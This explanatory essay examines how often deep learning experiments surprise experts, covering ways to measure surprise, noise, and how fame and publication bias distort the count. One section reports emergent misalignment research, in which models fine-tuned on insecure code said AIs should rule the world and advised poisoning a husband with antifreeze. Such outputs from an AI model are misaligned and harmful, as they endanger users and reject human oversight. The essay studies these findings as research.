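# How often deep learning experiments surprise experts, and how selection distorts the estimate

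## What is a surprising result, and why does its frequency matter?

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that trains neural networks, programs with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, on examples instead of hand-written rules. Researchers can predict little about how a particular network will turn out from existing theory, so they learn most of what they know by experiment. Some of the field's best-known experiments surprised the people who ran them, which gave deep learning a reputation for unpredictability. It is less clear whether ordinary experiments are as unpredictable. The question matters more in practice now that AI systems propose and run machine-learning experiments themselves, because a researcher who can predict an experiment's result has little reason to wait for it.

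### The dispute over waiting

Much of the interest comes from arguments about takeoff, a period in which AI systems doing AI research make AI progress much faster. Such systems might think many times faster than people, but their experiments would still run on physical chips. Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) states the sceptic's case before disputing it: "ML is empirical. You need to actually run the experiments to know what works." Experiments need computing power, or compute, so the sceptic argues that past a certain point, adding more AI researchers to write code makes no difference. The sceptic also denies that research could hold a fast, steady pace once every experiment is as efficient as possible, because ideas get harder to find and each new one takes more experiments than the last.

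In Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), the team that trained SmolLM3, a small open language model, writes that "reasoning alone isn't enough" to choose a training recipe. Their example is training on scientific papers from arXiv. One would expect this to improve a model because the papers contain so much knowledge, but in practice it doesn't, and it can make small models worse. The team's rule is to test every change.

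The opposite view appears in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on the dangers of superhuman AI. The supplement's page *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* concedes that even brilliant reasoners must sometimes wait. If a three-hour shopping trip includes two hours on horseback, a car ten times faster than the horse cuts the trip only to an hour and twelve minutes, because the shopping still takes an hour. But on this view, better thinking can reduce the time needed for testing. A good enough reasoner may notice that old observations already contain the answer, or find a quicker test that is just as reliable. It may run many rough tests in parallel, or use one experiment to answer several questions and separate the results afterwards. It can also build equipment that runs the experiment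 faster, or take its ten best guesses and build something that works whichever of them is true.

Running a quicker test doesn't require predicting the result. Inferring the answer from old observations works only if the reasoner can predict what the experiment would show, and building for ten guesses works only if one of them is right, so both depend on how often results are surprising. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares the experimental judgement of AI systems with that of human experts, notes that a researcher who can accurately predict an experiment's outcome need not run it, and can save the compute for experiments whose outcomes are uncertain. Fast thinkers will have to wait for many results if even the best forecaster is often surprised, but may be able to skip much of the waiting if surprises are rare.

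Forethought's essay includes a limiting case in which thought replaces compute entirely, because an unlimited supply of AI researchers could work through a neural network's arithmetic in their heads. Davidson grants that nobody could do this in practice. It also has little to do with foresight, since the researchers would be running the experiment mentally instead of predicting its result.

The sceptic usually cites famous surprises. MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024) describes how two OpenAI researchers accidentally left small experiments running for days instead of hours, and came back to find that networks which had only memorised sums had learned to add. They called this grokking. The article also covers double descent, in which a model's error falls, rises and then falls again as the model grows, and quotes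 the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak as saying that "often when you do an experiment it surprises you". The essay *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* argues from past examples that we should expect weird and surprising phenomena as systems get larger.

The book's supplement also relies on a famous case, but one in which foresight succeeded. Einstein's general relativity was not tested on new data for eight years, but the delay mattered little because the theory already explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit. Neither this example nor grokking comes with a count of comparable ordinary cases.

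The number of experiments researchers run doesn't settle much either, because it depends on how easy testing is as well as how much it is needed. Hugging Face's team ran more than 100 small tests while building SmolLM3, but may not have needed them all. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that software engineers test constantly because testing is easy, whereas builders of space probes, who can't, put far more thought into each design. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes experts' disagreement over self-accelerating AI research mainly to a lack of strong evidence, and measuring how often results surprise experts would supply some.

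### What an experiment consists of

A *run* is one execution of a training or evaluation job. In a training run, the computer feeds the network a batch of examples, measures the error in its outputs (the *loss*), slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers (the *parameters*) to reduce the loss, and repeats the cycle thousands of times. Researchers care most about *validation loss*, the loss on examples held back from training, because a network can do well on its training examples by memorising them.

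For language models the usual loss is cross-entropy on the next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), for instance, uses it as the main yardstick, on a fixed set of documents that do not overlap with the training data. For each of N tokens, one takes the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and averages the negative logarithms:

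loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

A loss of 3.28 means that the model gave the right token a probability of about 1 in 27, on a geometric average, since e to the power 3.28 is roughly 27. A lower loss is generally better, but Hugging Face's team warns that it doesn't necessarily mean a more capable model. Training on Wikipedia, for example, gives a lower loss than training on ordinary web pages because the next token is easier to guess. The team therefore also scores its models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions.

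A *hyperparameter* is a setting the researcher picks before the run, such as the learning rate (how far each nudge moves the parameters) or the batch size (how many examples go into each nudge). In an *ablation*, the researcher changes or removes one component of a training recipe and leaves the rest alone, to isolate that component's effect. The *random seed* is the number that starts the computer's random-number generator. It determines the parameters' starting values and the order of the training examples, so one recipe with two seeds yields two slightly different models. An *experiment* is one or more runs meant to answer a single question, such as whether a new learning rate beats the old one.

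Training runs take real time because each step starts from the parameters that the previous step produced. Extra chips can share the work within a step, but they cannot carry out step 5,000 before step 4,999. Run times vary widely. *modded nanoGPT WR*, by the blogger djdumpling (2026), describes a record in a public speed contest, where eight H100s (data-centre chips) trained a language model of 124 million parameters to a validation loss of 3.28 in 81.2 seconds. Hugging Face's standard ablation, on a model of one billion parameters, took about a day and a half on the same number of H100s, and the main SmolLM3 run occupied 384 chips for 30 days. To minds working at 10,000 times human speed, the figure used in If Anyone Builds It, the speed-contest run would seem to last nine days and the ablation 41 years.

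### Four ways to measure surprise

A result is surprising only relative to someone's expectation. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) compares 18 mathematical definitions of surprise and sorts them by whether they measure a mismatch between prediction and observation, the probability that the environment has changed, a mismatch corrected for the observer's confidence, or the size of the resulting change in belief. The paper's opening example is a person who opens the curtains and sees fresh snow after a forecast of warm sunshine. A neighbour who had read a more accurate forecast would not be surprised by the same snow.

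A surprising experimental result can be defined as one that a forecast made beforehand judged unlikely. The forecast has to come first because people who already know a result tend to think they would have expected it, which is called hindsight bias. The forecast also has to name a quantity. Researchers at Anthropic, an AI developer, argued in 2022 that large models are predictable at a high level but have specific qualities that are unpredictable. Two people forecasting the same run could therefore report very different rates of surprise if one predicted the model's loss and the other predicted which tasks it would master.

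The crudest measure of surprise is *wrong direction*, where the forecaster expected a change to help and it hurt, or the reverse. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had five language models predict the effects of 269 changes to small machine-learning programs without seeing the outcomes. The models got the direction right for 69% to 82% of the changes, depending on the model, so 18% to 31% count as surprises by this measure. The measure is easy to apply, but it ignores confidence. It counts a wrong forecast made with 51% confidence the same as one made with certainty, even though the first forecaster would hardly be surprised.

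Checking only whether a prediction got the direction right ignores the size of the effect. Bansal and colleagues expressed every effect in standard deviations of the outcomes on the same task. For one proposal, to use label smoothing in a program that classifies leaves, Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted that the change would worsen the result, but it predicted a drop of 0.31 standard deviations and the actual drop was 1.16, nearly four times as large.

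A second approach is to ask forecasters for a range and count the results that fall outside it. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) assembled 682 real training runs and showed forecasters the first fifth of each. For each of eight later points, they asked for three values that the result had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of falling below. The outer two values enclose 80% of the forecaster's probability. If the forecaster is *calibrated*, meaning that events given a probability of 80% happen 80% of the time, one result in five will fall outside this range. Similarly, a calibrated forecaster's 90% intervals miss 10% of results.

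A well-calibrated forecaster's 90% intervals miss 10% of results in any field, but the intervals are wider in fields that are harder to predict. A 10% miss rate therefore doesn't show whether deep learning is predictable. A miss rate of 25% would show that the forecaster was overconfident, and a rate of 2% that the intervals were too wide. Anyone can push the rate close to zero by predicting that the loss will land somewhere between 0 and 20. Because the surprise rate depends on the forecaster as much as on the field, learning about the field requires finding out how narrow the intervals can get while still catching 90% of the results.

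*Surprisal* gets around the choice of a cut-off. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened:

surprisal = −log₂ p

With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit. An outcome given a probability of 50% carries 1 bit, one given 10% carries 3.3 bits, and one given 1% carries 6.6. *Human Perception of Surprise* (2018) objects that this measure treats "unlikely" as a stand-in for "unexpected" and leaves out people's prior beliefs. The objection is fair when p comes from a general statistic such as word frequency, but it is much weaker when p is the forecaster's own probability, as in the version that Modirshanechi and colleagues analyse.

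Average surprisal also penalises vagueness, which a count of misses does not. Somebody who gives even odds on every yes-or-no question scores exactly 1 bit each time, while a calibrated forecaster who is 90% sure each time averages 0.47 bits. But calculating surprisal requires stated probabilities. Bansal and colleagues asked for a single number per change, so surprisal can't be calculated from their data without adding assumptions. For a continuous quantity such as loss, the calculation uses a probability density, whose value depends on the unit of measurement.

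A *decision-changing surprise* is one that would make the researcher choose a different next step, which none of the measures above takes into account. In a program that identifies dog breeds, a proposed change made a penalty on large parameter values ten times stronger during an early stage of training. Opus 5.5 predicted that the score would fall by 1.29 standard deviations, but it rose by 1.00. A team that trusted the forecast would have skipped the change and missed the gain. With the leaf classifier, by contrast, the forecast badly understated the damage from label smoothing, but the team would have rejected it either way.

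Fame is a poor guide to this kind of surprise. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, counted 7,272 citations to the papers that introduced double descent, grokking and the lottery ticket hypothesis (the idea that a large network contains a small one that could have learned equally well alone), but found little evidence that the three appear in real applications. A result that attracts little attention can also be this kind of surprise. If two options are nearly tied, a forecast error of 0.003 in loss can lead to the wrong choice, although the mistake then matters very little.

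### Noise and failure

Some apparent surprises are only noise. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes comparing the scores of different training recipes as though running a recipe again would give the same score. Later, repeating one recipe with only the seed changed gave scores whose spread was about twice as large as the error that papers usually quote.

The *noise floor* is this variation between repeats of the same experiment, and no forecaster can predict it. *Signal and Noise* (2025) estimates the part due to seeds by training several models that differ only in their seed, then taking the standard deviation of their final scores. The floor differs a lot between settings. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), repeat runs of a 300-million-parameter model had a standard deviation of about 0.008 in loss. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, a 1.5-billion-parameter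 model trained at its best batch size varied by only 0.00075 across three separately drawn sets of training data.

Suppose a researcher compares single runs of two recipes and finds a gap of 0.01. At the higher noise level, and assuming a bell-shaped spread, two runs of the *same* recipe would differ by at least that much about 39% of the time. At the lower level, the gap is about nine times the standard deviation expected of such a difference, so it is almost certainly real, even though three repeats give only a rough estimate of the noise. *Record submissions*, the rules of a 2026 OpenAI contest for small language models, guards against mistaking noise for improvement by requiring an entry to beat the current best by 0.005 nats (the unit of loss under natural logarithms), with statistical evidence at p < 0.01.

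Noise inflates the wrong-direction count in particular, because the measured sign of a negligible effect is nearly random. Bansal and colleagues ran each change once, and many of the effects were smaller than a quarter of a standard deviation. Every model's accuracy rose when they excluded these small effects. So some of the 18% to 31% reflects chance instead of poor judgement, though without repeated runs nobody can say how much.

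Routine results can be very predictable. *Straight to Zero* (2025) reports that outcomes across many model sizes, batch sizes and training lengths largely matched theory, and that five seeds per setting gave almost the same loss. The exception was training at a constant, very high learning rate, where the loss sometimes spiked and did not recover. A forecaster who knows this can give wide intervals for those runs and narrow ones for the others.

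An experiment can fail without surprising anyone. Researchers usually say an experiment failed when the change they tried did not help, which happens constantly. The speed record that djdumpling describes came after dozens of failed experiments. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports*, a public list from an open model-training project, calls muP, a method of carrying hyperparameters from small models to large ones, "not worth it compared to our heuristic version." That verdict does not include what the team expected beforehand, so it does not show whether the result surprised anyone.

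Experiments can fail often without often surprising anyone, though the sceptic tends to infer surprise from failure. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) opens with the observation that many promising ideas don't work and that researchers ordinarily have to implement them to find out. Both claims may be true, but the second does not follow from the first. If 100 ideas each have a 10% chance of success, a forecaster who always predicts failure will be right about 90 times and surprised about ten times. At that same failure rate, the team could skip the failures if better judgement could identify the successes in advance. But if nobody can tell the ideas apart, skipping them all would mean missing every success, even though the surprise rate is only 10%.

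Crashes should be counted separately, because a run that crashes from a software bug provides little evidence about the idea under test. Bansal and colleagues started with 288 proposals and dropped 19 because the run had failed or a model had returned no usable prediction.

### One hundred invented experiments

An invented example shows how much these choices can change the answer. A team tests 100 changes to a training recipe, running each experiment five times with different seeds, for 500 runs in total. The team adopts a change if it lowers the validation loss by at least 0.01. The team runs the experiments in batches of five and decides what to try next after each batch, which makes 20 decisions.

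Three forecasters record a prediction before every experiment: the person who proposed the idea, an outside expert, and a language model given the logs of earlier runs. Each forecast includes the direction of the effect, a confidence in that direction, and a 90% interval for the effect's size. The confidence is always 90% for the proposer, 75% for the expert, and 80% for the model. A surprise is decision-changing if following the forecast would have put the wrong changes into the recipe.

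| | Author | Outside expert | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong direction, out of 100 experiments | 40 | 26 | 20 |
| Outside the 90% interval, out of 100 experiments | 30 | 10 | 16 |
| Average surprisal of the direction, in bits | 1.42 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Decision-changing, out of 100 experiments | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| Decision-changing, as a share of 500 runs | 2.4% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| Decisions with at least one such surprise, out of 20 | 9 (45%) | 6 (30%) | 4 (20%) |

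The author gets 60 directions right but averages more surprisal than the 1 bit per experiment that even odds would give, because the author's high confidence means each of the 40 errors adds 3.3 bits. The expert's intervals miss exactly as often as they should, but they are wide, and the expert is wrong about direction more often than the model. The model's narrower intervals miss 16 times instead of 10, which makes it somewhat overconfident about size, but its advice would still do the least harm.

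The author predicted the wrong direction 40 times, but there were only 12 decision-changing surprises, mostly because many of the effects were small. In 29 of the 40 errors, both the forecast and the result were below a 0.01 improvement, so the team would have kept the same recipe either way. The other 11 forecasts would have misled the team. The twelfth surprise came from an experiment where the author predicted the right direction but expected an improvement of 0.004 and got 0.03.

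The denominator then moves the figure again, with no change in the results. Dividing by runs gives a low rate almost automatically, because four of the five runs in each experiment only repeat the first with a new seed. Dividing by decisions gives a high one, because a single bad forecast is enough to spoil a batch. If each experiment has probability q of a decision-changing surprise, and the surprises are independent, a batch of k experiments contains at least one with probability

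1 − (1 − q)^k

For q = 0.12 and k = 5 this comes to 47%, close to the author's nine batches in 20.

Counting only surprises that change a decision, the same 100 experiments can yield a rate from 1% to 45%. Barak's "often" is compatible with most of that range. People who report surprises often ran the experiments themselves, and they tend to count surprises per experiment. A fast AI research group choosing whether to wait would want the rate for its own best forecaster, counted per decision.

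## Do famous surprises represent the typical experiment?

Famous surprises are a poor guide to the typical experiment, because surprise helps make a result famous. People still talk about grokking because it was unexpected, but researchers seldom mention a run whose loss ends up about where they expected. Estimating the surprise rate for all experiments from the famous cases requires knowing how much more likely people are to remember a surprising result than an expected one, and that can't be learned from a list of famous results.

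### How a result becomes famous

One well-documented case is *emergent misalignment*, in which a language model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and their colleagues *fine-tuned* (further trained) several models, including GPT-4o, which then ran most versions of ChatGPT. The training data consisted of 6,000 coding requests answered with code that contained undisclosed security holes. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that a fine-tuned model, when asked for its philosophical thoughts, answered that AIs should rule the world. It also advised a user who was tired of a husband to bake him muffins laced with antifreeze.

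The team found this by accident while studying whether models can describe their own habits. They asked the model to rate the security of its code, and it answered 15 out of 100. They then asked how well aligned it was with human values, and it answered 40. The second answer made them look further. If it had been 95, they would probably have continued the original project.

Researchers follow up what they can't explain, so a strange result is more likely to become a paper than an expected one. But an unexpected result also looks like a bug, so a busy researcher may throw it away. Few people would write a paper about another kind of surprise, a change that should have helped but did nothing.

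Surprise also influences what journals publish, which is one source of publication bias. Nature released the referees' reports on *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, by Betley and colleagues. One referee, listing reasons the work was significant, called the jump from insecure code to misanthropy "very surprising". Another objected that the paper's scientific value seemed to rest entirely on its being a "surprise discovery", and argued that earlier work had made it unsurprising. Both referees treated surprise as part of the case for publication. The team replied that experienced researchers had found the result surprising.

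An unexplained result also tends to attract more citations, because it gives other researchers more to work on than a result that confirms what they already believed. Betley and colleagues told the journal that their paper had collected 72 citations in a little over seven months, and that researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had all published follow-up work.

The last step is memory. In 1973 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the *availability heuristic*, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one experiment, people heard a list of either 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, or 19 famous men and 20 less famous women. Most wrongly thought the famous group was larger. Researchers can make the same mistake if they recall examples to estimate how often experiments surprise them.

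Most people's impression of deep learning is subject to both availability and *survivorship bias*. Because some experiments are easier to recall than others, availability would mislead even someone who had watched every experiment in the field. Survivorship bias is the error of judging a whole group by the members that got through a filter, in this case publication. It would mislead someone who had read only the published papers, even if they remembered them all perfectly.

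### Correcting for the forgotten experiments

The *retention ratio*, R, is how many times likelier a surprising result is to be remembered than an expected one. Suppose that a share s of all experiments are surprising, that people remember a surprising result with probability a, and that they remember an expected one with probability b. Then R = a/b. Out of all experiments, a share s × a are surprising and remembered, while (1 − s) × b are expected and remembered. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds of surprise among remembered experiments:

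remembered odds = (s / (1 − s)) × R

Turning this round gives the correction:

odds among all experiments = remembered odds / R

If a hypothetical list of 20 famous results included 16 surprising ones, the remembered odds of surprise would be 16 to 4, or 4. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds turns them back into a rate.

| Retention ratio | Odds of surprise among all experiments | Surprise rate |
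|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 80% |
| 10 | 0.4 | 29% |
| 100 | 0.04 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 0.004 | 0.4% |

The same 20 results could come from a field where most experiments surprise people or from one where almost none do. In the third row, for example, people might remember one in 1,000 surprising results and one in 100,000 expected results. The 16 famous surprises would then represent 16,000 surprising experiments, and the four famous expected results would represent 400,000 experiments that went as expected.

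A longer list wouldn't help much. If it had 200 famous results and 160 were surprising, we would know more precisely that about 80% of famous results are surprising, but we would know no more about R, and the table would be the same.

Modest preferences for surprising results can multiply into a ratio in the hundreds. Suppose, again with invented figures, that surprising results are three times as likely as other results to be written up, then twice as likely to be published, four times as likely to be widely cited and five times as likely to be recalled. The overall ratio would be 3 × 2 × 4 × 5 = 120. If researchers first discarded half of their surprising results as suspected bugs, the ratio would fall to 60.

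Measuring R directly would require a record of the forgotten experiments, with forecasts made before they were run. Anyone with such a record could count the surprises in it and wouldn't need the famous list.

### Judging surprise after the fact

The calculation also assumes that we can tell which of the 20 results were surprising, which is hard once everybody knows how they turned out. Fischhoff (1975) gave people a passage about a historical or clinical event, along with four possible outcomes. Some groups read only the passage. The others also read a final sentence naming one of the outcomes as the true one, and for three of every four of these groups that sentence was false. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been. People tended to give a higher probability to the outcome they had been told was true, even when it was false, and being told an outcome also changed which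 facts in the passage they considered relevant.

*On the psychology of experimental surprises* (Slovic and Fischhoff, 1977) addresses observers who call a study's results highly predictable and conclude that the study "need not have been conducted". In its first experiment, some participants learned how the first trial of a study had come out, while others only imagined that outcome. Those who believed the result was real gave higher estimates of how likely repetitions were to produce it again. A team that reviews its finished experiments to see which ones it could have skipped also knows the results, so it will probably find too many.

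Hindsight bias is itself a famous result, and attempts to replicate it have had mixed success. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's study, two of which failed. Chen and colleagues' *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021) reports the successful one, with 890 participants. The same team repeated Slovic and Fischhoff's first experiment with 608 people and again found the bias. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* puts that effect at 0.40 standard deviations. If ratings are normally distributed, a randomly chosen person who knew the result would give a higher estimate than one who didn't about 61% of the time. This is a good reason to discount people who call a result obvious afterwards, but the effect is too small to show that none of them expected it.

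Researchers' own accounts can overstate or understate their surprise. Those who want to publish have a reason to stress how unexpected a result was. Others hide a surprise by presenting a hypothesis they formed after seeing the results as if it had come first, which is known as HARKing.

### The emergent misalignment survey

Betley and Evans's team is unusual in having asked other researchers what they expected before releasing its paper. The blogger thezvi quotes Evans's account in *On Emergent Misalignment*. The team showed researchers a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in among other plausible ones, and asked how surprising or expected each would be. Overall, the researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans.

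This design deals with hindsight bias, because the respondents didn't know the results and nothing on the list marked the real ones. It is less useful for measuring surprise. Evans's announcement gives neither the number of respondents nor their ratings, and he called the survey "a little survey" in the 80,000 Hours interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. Rating something "highly surprising" also doesn't give it a probability, so the answers can't be converted into surprisal.

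How surprising a result is also depends on how specifically it is described. A model praising Hitler after learning to write insecure code is a very specific outcome, and such outcomes are nearly always improbable beforehand. Someone might have thought it quite likely that bad training examples would do some wider damage and still have been astonished by the form it took.

Several of the people thezvi quotes were in roughly this position. Colin Fraser had predicted that interfering with some of a model's preferences would disturb others unpredictably, and wrote, "Tbh I did predict it and I'm still surprised." Roon, another commentator, was surprised by how far the effect spread from bad code alone, but not by emergent misalignment itself. A commenter named Will thought it straightforward that training a model to undermine people in one domain would make it worse in others. When Evans cited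 the survey, Will replied that he disagreed with the researchers who had answered it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, however, admitted that he wouldn't have predicted the outcome.

A forecast written down in advance would be better evidence than any of these recollections. The closest thing to one is a 2024 paper by Arditi and colleagues, which found that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls whether it refuses harmful requests. The sceptical referee argued that this made the new result unsurprising, since a narrow dataset could switch refusal off everywhere. But Betley and colleagues had compared their models with *jailbroken* ones, which researchers had fine-tuned to stop refusing, and the two behaved very differently. A jailbroken model helps a user who asks for something harmful, while the misaligned models offered harmful advice, such as antifreeze recipes, to users who hadn't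 asked for it. That behaviour is hard to predict from Arditi's finding.

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, the version of the study published in Nature, states in its supplement that, to the team's knowledge, nobody had predicted this type of behaviour. Evans has said in a forum discussion that he would have expected the model to stay helpful and harmless on ordinary prompts, because fine-tuning through OpenAI's service usually leaves abilities outside the training examples intact. The result therefore probably surprised most researchers.

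This is still only one case, and it was chosen because it was surprising. The team ran the survey after getting a strange result, and hardly anyone surveys colleagues about a result they expected. Similar surveys for all 20 results on the invented list could correct the count of 16, but they wouldn't measure the retention ratio R. If only eight of the 20 had been surprising, the remembered odds would fall from 4 to 0.67. The surprise rate would then be about 6% if R is 10, and 0.7% if R is 100.

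### Why striking first results shrink

Even a real surprise is often smaller the second time. A measured effect is the true effect plus noise, and when researchers pick out the largest of many measurements, they tend to pick ones in which the noise happened to push upwards. A repeat gets fresh noise, which is as likely to push down as up. If true effects and noise are both bell-shaped, the result to expect from a repeat is

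expected repeat = μ + (τ² / (τ² + σ²)) × (first result − μ)

where μ is the average true effect, τ is the standard deviation of the true effects and σ is that of the noise. The fraction is always below one when there is any noise, so the expected repeat lies closer to the average.

Suppose a team tries 100 changes whose true effects on the loss average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.01. It tests each change with one run against a new baseline run, and repeat runs have a standard deviation of 0.008, the higher of the two noise levels given earlier. The noise in each comparison then has a standard deviation of about 0.011. The best of the 100 changes will typically seem to improve the loss by about 0.038, but a repeat of the comparison should show an improvement of only about 0.017. With five seeds on each side of every comparison, the best change would typically seem to improve the loss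 by about 0.028, and a repeat should show about 0.022.

Selecting the test questions can have the same effect as selecting the runs. According to Quanta Magazine, the model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions, but 5.9% of the time on a larger group. The sceptical referee complained that the rate was much lower on the 48 preregistered questions, and around 3% or less for every model except GPT-4o. Betley and colleagues answered that they included those questions to show that the effect wasn't an artefact of the original eight, and that its existence mattered more than its exact size.

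Some outsiders who repeated the experiment were less impressed. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on the same data and asking what it would do as ruler of the world. The model replied that it would make kindness and understanding mandatory. One such answer proves little, since thezvi puts the rate of bad answers to that question at only about 50%. As Evans told a critic, the original paper claimed only that its models misbehave more often than the control models.

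Later experiments have confirmed that emergent misalignment exists, and some found much higher rates. The replies to the referees cite 48% for GPT-4.1, a stronger model, trained on insecure code, and up to 40% for other models trained on bad medical, financial or sporting advice. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports emergent misalignment in all four of its models after fine-tuning on each of three datasets. The higher rates are not a fair sample either, because by then researchers were looking for models and data that would produce the effect.

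The low figures are harder to interpret. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on harmless but odd preferences. Misaligned answers made up 5.9% of coherent answers (54 of 918) after training on aesthetic preferences, and 4.5% after training on scatological ones. Another team had reported 4.0% after training on explicitly misaligned code. So a rate of around 5% doesn't show that a model has learned malice from malicious examples. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that the measured rate depends on the judge, the cut-off and the questions, and that common tests can count a loss of ability as a change in behaviour.

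Few surprising results get this much checking. In a pilot study for *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), none of ten papers cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its central claim. With such a small sample, the true share of papers that cite one could be as high as 28%. When nobody repeats an experiment, people continue to remember the figure it first reported.

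### The dispute over emergent abilities

A surprise can also shrink when researchers measure the same models differently. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability *emergent* if it is absent in smaller models but present in larger ones. On some tasks, such as arithmetic, scores stayed near zero as models grew and then rose steeply, so nobody could have predicted the rise by extending the earlier scores. These sudden rises became one of the best-known examples of deep learning's unpredictability.

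Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that many of these jumps came from how the tests were scored. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. As p rises from 50% to 70%, 90% and 98%, the score rises from 0.1% to 3%, 35% and 82%, so steady improvement on each token can look like a sudden jump in the score. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3 models' arithmetic with a measure that gave partial credit, the improvement looked much smoother. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on a large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a near miss.

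Someone could therefore have predicted the jump from the accuracy per token, but not by extrapolating from scores near zero. The jump still matters in practice because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong.

Later work has not explained every jump as an effect of scoring. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that performance on some tasks was no better than guessing until a model's training loss fell below a certain threshold, even under measures that give partial credit. Models of different sizes with the same loss performed about equally well, so once researchers have seen where the threshold lies for one model, they can use the loss to predict when the next will cross it. The first crossing may therefore surprise researchers and become famous, even though later ones are much easier to predict.

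## Does the published record contain too many surprises or too few?

Publication filters experiments differently from fame. In the best-known kind of publication bias, journals publish successes and leave out failures. A failure is surprising only if somebody expected a success, so a record that lacks most of the field's failures could contain too many surprises or too few, depending on what researchers had expected of the missing experiments.

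### Positive results and expected results

Here, a result is positive if it shows an effect or an improvement, and negative if it doesn't. Positive and negative results can each be expected or surprising, which gives four kinds of result.

| Kind of result | Example | Chance of publication |
|---|---|---|
| Expected positive | A promising new method beats the old one | Fair, if the improvement is large enough |
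| Expected negative | A long-shot change to a training recipe doesn't help | Close to zero |
| Unexpected positive | Grokking | High |
| Unexpected negative | Training on scientific papers fails to improve a small model | Low, unless it overturns something well known |

Emergent misalignment is also an unexpected positive. An unexpected negative makes a duller story, but it can change a decision just as much.

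### Evidence that failures go missing

One of the most detailed measurements comes from a small subfield in which researchers try to solve the equations of fluid flow faster with neural networks than with standard numerical methods. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) took a random sample of articles from this subfield and found 232 whose abstracts mentioned positive or negative experimental results. Of these, 220 mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both, and none mentioned only negative ones.

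Many of the successes were also weaker than they looked. Of 76 articles that claimed to beat a standard method, McGreivy and Hakim judged that 60 (79%) had used a weak baseline, meaning the standard method was slower than it needed to be. Some articles ran the standard method at a much higher accuracy than the neural network achieved, which made it slower. Others compared the network with an inefficient method when much better ones existed. When McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, the standard method won seven. In one of the other three, a claimed thousandfold speed-up shrank to sevenfold.

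They also looked for direct signs that researchers leave out unfavorable results. They compared the 76 articles with 60 others about physics-informed neural networks, which researchers in the area already knew to be slower than standard methods on these problems. In the first group, 80% of the abstracts compared methods by speed or amount of computation. Only 8% of the abstracts in the second group did, and only 12% of the articles in that group made such a comparison anywhere.

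This is strong evidence of selective reporting, but we can infer little from it about surprise. If the researchers behind the second group knew that their method was slower, they expected the negative results they left out. Including those results would make the literature less impressive without adding any surprises. McGreivy and Hakim also caution that they have evidence of biased reporting rather than proof, and that they studied only problems related to fluids.

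Similar habits show up elsewhere. *The Role of Review Process Failures in Affective State Estimation* (2025) examined research on recognising emotions from physiological signals and found that only four of the 21 papers that compared their accuracy with earlier work acknowledged an earlier result better than their own. In *Not Every Input Needs Everything*, Mai, Tran Quy and colleagues (2026) reviewed 2,289 studies of routing, which means deciding which part of a network, which model or which AI agent should handle an input. They judged 38% of the comparisons they appraised to be at high risk of bias. Only 25% of the empirical papers reported how much their results varied between seeds, so in the rest a reader can't easily tell a surprising gain from noise.

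Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning*, argue that when failures go unpublished, other teams waste effort trying the same ideas. One objection is that a failure may only show that the researcher tuned the method badly or made a programming mistake. Karl and colleagues answer that a small success can just as easily come from a lucky setting, so reviewers should demand careful experiments in both cases. They also point out that some negative results have been very useful. For example, the discovery that older networks struggled to learn from long sequences led to a design that fixed the problem.

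Karl and colleagues, however, see little sense in publishing a negative result that was obvious in advance. Existing venues are similarly selective. *I Can't Believe It's Not Better!*, a workshop series at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, presents unexpected negative results. MLSys' *Journal of Opportunities, Unexpected limitations, Retrospectives, Negative results, and Experiences* was set up for findings that its organisers say are "often quietly shelved". If such venues grew, they would add more failures to the record but favour surprising ones, so the record might exaggerate the surprise rate even more.

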